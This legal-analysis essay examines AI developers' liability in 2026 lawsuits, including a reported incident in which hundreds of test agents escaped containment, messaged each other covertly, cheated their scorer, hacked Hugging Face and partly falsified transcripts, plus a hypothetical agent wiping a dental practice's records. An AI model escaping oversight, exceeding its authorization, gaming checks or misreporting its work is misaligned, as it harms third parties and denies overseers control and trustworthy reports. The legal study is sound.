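OpenAI's position is harder to defend when its own staff had noticed the user. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Victims and their families have sued OpenAI in federal court in California. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting that OpenAI flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed calling the police but decided against it.

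OpenAI denies that it had a therapist's duty to warn. In papers released on December 7, it says the plaintiffs quote her conversations selectively, that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of her requests, and that it advised her more than 500 times to seek professional help. OpenAI also disputes that an update in the fall of 2025 made violent material easier to get, saying she complained about the new model and then used ChatGPT over 90% less.

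These figures are evidence that OpenAI took precautions, which matters for breach, but also that its software had detected a problem 1,800 times, which matters for foreseeability. OpenAI can answer that an automatic refusal does not mean that any person knew about her. A court that accepted this would have to explain why a company is responsible for its software's output but not for what the software detects. The refusals would also be weaker evidence if many were for harmless requests, so the plaintiffs need to compare her record with those of ordinary users.

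### Raine and the suits over self-harm

OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT became the closest confidant of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and validated his self-destructive thoughts before he died by suicide. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his death. According to Calvert, OpenAI also cited his existing problems and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to sources of help, including crisis lines and people he trusted.

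Misuse is a good defense only if the company could not reasonably have anticipated it. A teenager discussing suicide with a chatbot is easier to foresee than most of the events in these cases, and OpenAI evidently did foresee it, because its system refers users to crisis lines. OpenAI has better arguments on breach and causation. It can argue that these safeguards were reasonable and that many things contribute to a suicide. Causation is difficult for any plaintiff to prove here, because nobody can test how Adam's last months would have gone without ChatGPT.

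No court appears to have ruled on duty or foreseeability in *Raine* by early December 2026. Judge Stephen Murphy's order of February 3 in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped it with similar suits so that one judge could manage them. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases. The order is procedural and does not assess the allegations. Florida's attorney general has also sued, in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), and those claims are likewise unproven.

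In April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended for about three weeks, until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fueled his delusions. The order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. But OpenAI no longer had to pick one dangerous user out of millions, because the woman had identified him, and the precaution of keeping one account suspended takes almost no effort.

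### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under European product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. But it escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive keeps this "development-risk" defense, though member countries can exclude it for certain products.

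The defense is narrower than it sounds. The EU Court of Justice held in 1997 that the defense depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the manufacturer knew or what was usual in its industry. Under the revised Directive, the relevant period also lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example through updates. A developer that learns of a dangerous behavior a month after release, while still updating the model, cannot rely on having been unaware of it at release.

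An English judge interpreted the same defense in the older directive in *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), a suit by people infected with hepatitis C through transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but at first they had no test to show which bags were infected. The judge held that the defense did not apply, because a producer that knows of a risk and sells the product anyway is liable if it causes harm.

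If courts apply that reasoning to AI, a developer could not use the defense merely because it was unable to predict which of its chatbot's answers would be dangerous. It would have to show that the kind of failure was unknown. A developer whose medical chatbot invented a dose would probably fail, since invented answers are a known problem. The first company whose model harmed someone in a way that no researcher had described might succeed. Under the Directive, the patient would still have to prove a defect or benefit from a presumption of one, and courts would consider the developer's warnings when deciding what safety people were entitled to expect.

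### What a programmer knew

In most of these cases the question was what a company knew or should have known. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two computer programs make a contract. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program that one of B2C2's founders, Maxime Boonen, had largely written. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems cut off its supply of outside prices. B2C2's program fell back on a preset price of about ten bitcoins per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate, and Quoine's software automatically sold other customers' bitcoins to B2C2 at that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

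Quoine argued that the other customers were mistaken about the price. When only one side is mistaken, a court usually upholds the contract unless the other side knew of the mistake. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what Boonen had known and intended when he wrote the program, and at anything he learned before the trades. He had chosen the fallback price for the rare occasions when market data were missing. The majority found that he had not meant to exploit a mistake and ruled for B2C2.

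Jonathan Mance, a British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. But the test works because Boonen chose the price of ten bitcoins himself and could explain why, rather than because the program was deterministic. A neural network can also be deterministic, if nobody changes its weights and it makes no random choices. If B2C2 had trained one to maximize profit in simulated markets, it might have learned to quote absurd prices whenever a rival's system failed. Nobody would have written that rule or known about it, and B2C2 could have kept the money by truthfully saying so.

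A court could adapt the legal test by asking what the developer knew when it released or last updated the model. Test logs might show that the network had quoted such prices in simulations and that someone had read the results. If nobody had read them, the adapted legal test would still favor B2C2, because it depends on actual knowledge. Mance's approach does not have this problem, and negligence law largely avoids it because a developer that skipped a worthwhile test of its model is responsible for what that test would have shown.

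## Applying the reasoning to AI systems that act against instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Without being told to, hundreds of these agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Engineers call this a misaligned action, one in which an AI system pursues an aim that its developer and user did not intend. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

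Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had worked out a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they worked together on ways to cheat the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway.

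OpenAI staff had seen parts of this earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the outage did not know what the internal team had seen in May. The attack began within days. Courts normally treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company, so OpenAI can't easily defend itself by saying that one team didn't know what another had seen.

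### California's suit

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, the theory New Mexico used against Meta. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order, the return of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

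The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Unlike in a negligence suit, foreseeability is not a formal element of these claims, but the state has good reason to allege it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, relying on evidence that they knew of the danger.

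The claim that OpenAI misled people depends less on whether the company could have predicted the attack. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control. If that assurance was untrue in June, it was misleading whether or not an agent ever reached Hugging Face.

California also says later discoveries showed that OpenAI's agents gained access to or attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites, foreign government databases with health information, and OpenAI's own systems. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That number supports an order to prevent future incidents, but it is harder to use as proof of what OpenAI should have expected in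 July, because only incidents OpenAI already knew about are relevant to that question, and some of the 80 may have been minor.

The two sides differ on how OpenAI found out. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack. OpenAI's August account says that its own monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, and that its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and notified the company. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in publicly on July 16. Emails and alert records should show which account is correct and whether OpenAI's monitoring worked at all. No judge appears to have ruled on any of these claims by early December.

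### Suing over what an agent knew

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had sued OpenAI in the same court on September 29. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit relies on a California hacking law that applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" gets into a computer or causes someone else to. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

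LASST also cites a state law, in effect since January 2026, that bars companies from arguing that an AI system they developed or used "autonomously caused the harm". This prevents OpenAI from treating the agents as independent wrongdoers, much as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot in *Moffatt*. But the statute still allows other defenses, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. It also doesn't establish that OpenAI had the knowledge the hacking law requires. OpenAI's staff knew in May that agents were reaching the internet, which is different from knowing that they would enter Hugging Face's servers. Some agents wrote that their actions were unauthorized, but no court has held that an agent's written reasoning counts as its company's knowledge. Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, a judge would look for a person who had the required knowledge.

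LASST may not get that far, because it has to show that it has itself lost money or property. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had diverted staff time to oppose an insurer's policy. Hugging Face would have a more obvious injury, but LASST's founder told *WIRED* that it was not taking action.

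### "Every major AI lab"

According to Smalley, OpenAI answered that California seemed to be singling it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. This has support, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sue five AI companies to restrain their development of advanced models. They list further examples, alleging for instance that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

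The reply could help OpenAI on breach, because if several careful companies had the same accident, perhaps reasonable care doesn't prevent it. A judge could answer, as Learned Hand did about tugboats without radios, that a whole industry can be careless. OpenAI's defense would be especially weak if evidence showed that another lab, using an affordable precaution that OpenAI skipped, had tested similar models for months without an escape.

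The same reply could hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, since the company can hardly call something a surprise if every lab had identified it. But if the other labs found their incidents only because they went looking after July, their experience does not show what OpenAI should have known in June.

OpenAI's own publications are harder to explain away. Its September 2024 report on its o1 model describes a security test in which the target failed to start. The model got the answer anyway by using a misconfigured part of the test system. OpenAI considered this harmless, and the model never left the company's infrastructure. But a lawyer could present it as an early, small example of what happened in July, when agents with impossible tasks bypassed the test to find answers.

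OpenAI could point to outside experts who did not expect the attack. One of the three investigators wrote an essay for Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A court would need to know which part was surprising, because under *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* only the kind of harm had to be foreseeable. Perhaps nobody expected 700 agents to organize themselves, while most specialists expected that a single agent might break out of a badly sealed test. OpenAI will probably lose on foreseeability if the judge defines the harm as an agent entering a stranger's computer, but it has a real argument if she defines it as a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents.

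### Safety reports as evidence of knowledge

AI developers publish much about their models' failures. A system card, released with a new model, describes how the developer tested it and what went wrong, and an incident report explains a later failure. The rule against hearsay, which excludes many statements made outside court, does not stop a plaintiff from using a company's own statements, including these documents, against it. A system card can show that the company knew of a danger before the injury. An incident report can reveal what staff had noticed earlier, as OpenAI's report revealed what its staff had noticed in May. Much of LASST's account of the attack comes from technical reports by OpenAI and METR.

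Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, and California has a similar rule. A plaintiff therefore shouldn't be able to use OpenAI's new, more isolated test environments to prove that it was careless, though a jury might hear about them if OpenAI claimed that such environments were not feasible. Courts generally have not extended this protection to the investigation that led to the repair.

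The ruling in *Garcia* already raised the worry that companies will test less, and they may also write less down or keep outsiders away. METR's report says the investigators were "consciously aware" that they might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers after serious incidents, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A judge should know that the most independent account of the attack came from people who needed to stay on good terms with OpenAI, and that OpenAI could redact nonpublic information from the report.

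Some companies have asked courts to keep their internal safety reviews confidential. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to do so for routine reviews done before an accident. It reasoned that companies already have strong incentives to look for hazards, including avoiding lawsuits. This is persuasive for a cruise line, because passengers who slip on a wet deck will know about the hazard. It is weaker for an AI developer that could avoid learning about a rare behavior by not testing for it, because outsiders might never discover it.

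As a compromise, federal aviation law lets people suing for damages use the facts that National Transportation Safety Board investigators gathered, but not the conclusions of the Board's accident reports. A similar rule for AI would give a plaintiff the logs but not the developer's analysis of who was at fault. The drawback is that logs can be expensive to analyze. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI and had AI agents read most of the material because there was too much for people. Without the developer's analysis, a small business might not be able to do much with the same logs.

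Disclosure required by statute is less vulnerable because a company can't stop it to protect itself in court. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety policies and report certain incidents to the state. However, its loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury, so that category may not have applied to Hugging Face.

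Nobody yet knows how much lawsuits discourage disclosure. Researchers could count the failures described in system cards before and after the suits of autumn 2026, and compare companies that have been sued with those that haven't. They would have to allow for newer models being better and so perhaps failing less often. They could also check how many tests each company reports running, because a company that has become more secretive might describe fewer failures without running fewer tests.

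### A coding agent on a stranger's server

The Hugging Face attack is unusual because OpenAI both built and ran the agents. More often, one company will build an agent and another will use it. Suppose a retailer uses a developer's coding agent to speed up its website and tells it to work only on the retailer's own machines. In the retailer's files, the agent finds an old password that also opens a server at a dental practice, which once shared a contractor with the retailer. The agent tries to use that server for extra computing power, corrupts the software that starts the machine and erases the patient records. The practice has no contract with either company.

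The practice can probably establish a duty of care even though it never dealt with either company, since the victims in *Benavides* were strangers to Tesla too. The developer may say that it only supplied a tool and did not control the password, but that mostly concerns whether the developer was careful enough.

To prove breach, the practice needs to name a precaution. The developer could have made the agent ask for permission before logging in to a machine that wasn't on an approved list. The retailer could have deleted old passwords. A jury could weigh each of these under the Hand formula.

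Causation involves two questions. The practice has to show that the agent did the damage, which it can do by matching the login times on its server with the agent's logs. It also has to show that the missing precaution would have made a difference, and for this nobody needs to understand the model's weights. An expert can build a copy of the retailer's system, run the same version of the agent many times with and without the permission check, and count how often it enters the wrong machine:

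chance that the check would have prevented the damage = (rate without − rate with) ÷ rate without

If the agent enters the practice's server in 40 of 1,000 runs without the check and in 4 of 1,000 with it, the chance that the check would have prevented the break-in is 36 ÷ 40, or 90%, which easily satisfies the civil standard of more likely than not. If the agent still enters in 25 runs with the check, the chance is 37.5%, and the practice loses on this precaution. To meet the standard, the check has to cut the rate of break-ins by more than half. The calculation assumes that the copy is realistic and that the check never causes a break-in that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

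OpenAI's analysis of its own incident contains evidence of this sort. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the security test, about 22%, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. This pattern, which can be seen without inspecting the network, suggests that letting agents abandon hopeless tasks would have reduced the misbehavior. It isn't proof, because agents on hard tasks also ran longer and had more time to find the board. Rerunning the test with an option to give up would provide better evidence.

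The practice would need help from the developer, which may have retired the model or kept no copy of the exact version. Logs can also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The practice should therefore check the agent's record against its own server's. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation of a serious incident, including tracing the behavior to particular training runs, could take weeks or months. A court might need that kind of investigation to order a repair that works, though not to decide who pays for a broken server.

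### Changing three facts

Suppose the agent had used a stray password on someone else's machine in 30 of the developer's own 10,000 test runs. The developer could no longer claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, and the case would depend on what it did about those 30 runs. It might have a good defense if it had added the permission check, tested again and found no further cases. Publishing the result in a system card would help the developer against the retailer, which could have read it and removed its passwords, but not against the practice, which had no reason to read about a product it didn't use.

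The developer has a stronger defense if the behavior was new. It will argue that nobody had seen a coding agent take over a dentist's server for extra computing power. The practice will reply that the harm was an agent entering a computer without permission, which every developer has known about since at least July 2026. A court that follows *Hughes* should prefer the practice's description. Even if the court accepts that the behavior was unknown, the developer loses this defense if a worthwhile test would have revealed it. If no such test existed, the negligence claim fails and the practice would have to rely on strict product liability, perhaps with the malfunction doctrine to help it prove a defect.

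Finally, suppose the developer had supplied the permission check and the retailer had switched it off to save time. The retailer is the easiest party to hold liable, and the developer will argue that the retailer alone caused the damage. That argument should succeed if the retailer had to make a deliberate effort to switch off the check and ignored a clear warning. It is less convincing if the developer offered a one-click option for uninterrupted work and knew that most customers used it. In most states a jury could divide responsibility, as the jurors did between Tesla and its driver.

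OpenAI ran the tests itself, so it had no customer to blame. It had a legitimate reason to reduce the safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model can do if it refuses to try. But a company that removes one protection has to rely more on the others, much as a mechanic who takes the guard off a machine should first disconnect the power. OpenAI relied on isolating the agents, and some of its staff had known since May that the isolation had gaps.

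### When the only loss is money

Someone who sues for negligence may still recover very little, because the economic loss rule usually bars recovery for financial losses that don't result from injury to the plaintiff's own body or property. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak drove thousands of residents out of their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses sued for the customers they lost. California's Supreme Court rejected the claims. It saw no workable way to decide which businesses were close enough to be compensated, because each business that loses income also buys less from others.

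In the dental example, the rule might work like this:

| Loss | Amount | Likely result in negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the server | $8,000 | Recoverable, as damage to the practice's property |
| Rebuilding the patient records | $32,000 | Uncertain, because courts disagree about whether data are property |
| Income the practice lost while closed | $60,000 | Recoverable if it resulted from damage to the practice's property |
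| Orders lost by a laboratory that makes crowns for the practice | $15,000 | Not recoverable |

If the agent had erased the records and left the machine working, most of the practice's claim could depend on whether lost data counts as physical damage. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of a computer's programming as physical damage, but in 2003 a California appeals court held that a company had suffered no "direct physical loss" when it lost a database during a computer upgrade. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles the question for negligence. It would be odd if the practice could recover $8,000 for a machine it can reorder but nothing for records that took years to collect.

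Hacking statutes avoid this problem. California's, for example, lets the owner of a computer recover losses caused by a break-in, including the cost of checking for damage. But these statutes require that someone acted knowingly. A victim of a misaligned action can therefore be left with a negligence claim that excludes much of the loss and a statutory claim that fails because nobody acted knowingly. Hugging Face could face the same difficulty if most of its costs were for investigating the attack and replacing credentials. California's suit does not, because the state can seek penalties and a court order without proving a loss.

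### Negligence as it stands

Some scholars think existing law can handle much of this. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), an analysis from the research organization RAND, concludes that developers already face considerable liability, especially if they release models without rigorous testing and the industry's leading safety practices. It also finds much uncertainty about how courts will apply the old rules, partly because states differ. According to the analysis, developers should plan for this uncertainty and legislators could clarify the law.

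A negligence rule has the advantage of rewarding precautions, because a developer that runs good tests and fixes the problems they reveal is less likely to lose in court. Its weakness is that the injured person has to identify the missing precaution, and for a new kind of system the only people who know which precautions are feasible may work for the developers. If nobody knows how to prevent a kind of failure, the developer wins however much harm the failure causes.

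### Strict liability and damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, addresses that weakness in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that courts should treat developing the most advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Even careful developers would then have to pay for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. OpenAI's reply to California could backfire under this rule, because if every major lab has lost control of its agents despite taking care, developing them comes close to the definition of an activity that care can't make safe.

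Weil is mainly concerned with harm so large that no company could pay for it and no insurer would cover it. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter such a disaster, because the company would go bankrupt or there might be no working courts. He therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something worse, even if nobody acted with malice. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, an expected cost of $10 million, and a one-in-100 chance of a small, related accident for which someone can sue. If a court adds $1 billion in punitive damages for each such accident, the developer's expected payment is also $10 million, so it has a reason to spend up to that amount on preventing the disaster.

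This would give developers an incentive that ordinary damages can't, but it requires a jury to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the jury chose one in ten million instead of one in a million, the award would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, and no evidence available today could settle which estimate is right. The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. If the small accident were the one at the dental practice, which lost $100,000, a $1 billion award would be 10,000 times the compensation. Weil's proposal might work better as a fee or an insurance requirement set by a legislature, with specialists estimating the risk in advance.

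### Objective standards and AI employees

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew, but Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think AI programs have no intentions for a court to find. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), they would hold the people and companies that design and use these programs to objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable steps to reduce the risk. They also think a company shouldn't get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI system. Judge Lin had a similar concern about discrimination laws in *Mobley*.

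Their approach would fill the gap in the hacking statute. If an employee of the retailer had broken into the dental practice's server, the statute would apply because she knew what she was doing, but an AI agent can do the same damage without anyone knowing. Legislators could replace "knowingly" with a duty to take reasonable care that one's agents stay out of other people's computers, at least in civil suits. The practice would still have to prove carelessness, but it might recover all its losses. Imprisoning someone under an objective standard would be much harder to justify.

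A third group would treat an AI system like an employee. An employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), Mihailis Diamantis argues that a corporation should answer for an algorithm it controls and benefits from. Under such a rule, the dental practice could sue the retailer without showing that the retailer was careless, and the retailer could choose its agents and insurance with that liability in mind.

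Employers usually aren't liable when an employee goes off on business of her own, and this exception would be hard to apply to some AI agents. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were using forbidden means to pass the test they had been given, like a salesman who lies to meet his quota, and the salesman's employer would be liable. But OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered access and information for the group. *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) suggests an answer. A drunk sailor returning to his ship at night opened valves on the dry dock where it was being repaired, and part of the dock sank. The government had to pay, although the sailor was serving no government purpose, because the accident arose from risks characteristic of the government's activity. Courts could ask whether the harm an agent caused arose from risks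 characteristic of its operator's activity, and then the agent's aims would hardly matter.

The comparison has other gaps. An employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, so a court would have to decide what a reasonable agent would have done in the dentist's server. It would also have to decide who counts as the employer. The retailer gave the instructions, but the developer trained the agent, can change its behavior, and may be watching it while it works.

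### Regulation instead of lawsuits

Others would rather have a regulator set safety rules in advance. The classic comparison of regulation and lawsuits is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). According to the paper, lawsuits work better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them, and they cost less to administer because courts act only after an accident. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue.

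Developers of advanced AI know far more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability. But there are also reasons to regulate, since some possible harms exceed what developers could pay, and victims may not realize that an AI agent was responsible. Hugging Face could trace its intruder because it is a technology company and OpenAI came forward, but the dental practice might have blamed a faulty disk. Shavell concluded that society often needs both liability and regulation, and that following the rules shouldn't automatically protect a company from liability, since a regulator can miss dangers that the company sees.

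In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball suggested letting developers submit to private standards bodies licensed by the government in return for protection from many injury suits. Developers would know in advance what they have to do, which they can't when juries set the requirements. If the standards were flawed, people hurt by a certified system would bear the losses unless the protection came with a compensation fund. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often certified systems cause serious harm, and nobody could estimate that before the standards bodies existed.

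### Bills in the Senate

Congress has proposals of both kinds. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and let injured people and attorneys general sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. The act would settle whether software is a product, which *Garcia* and *Rodgers* left uncertain. A company that substantially changed an AI system it uses could become liable like a developer, so the retailer that switched off a safeguard might be covered. States could keep stronger protections.

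Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the model's specifications and known limitations and keep them up to date, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. Developers would therefore gain protection by disclosing the kind of information that plaintiffs now use as evidence. The bill would have little effect on the dental practice, which was not a client of a professional using the system. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 would have to be reintroduced.
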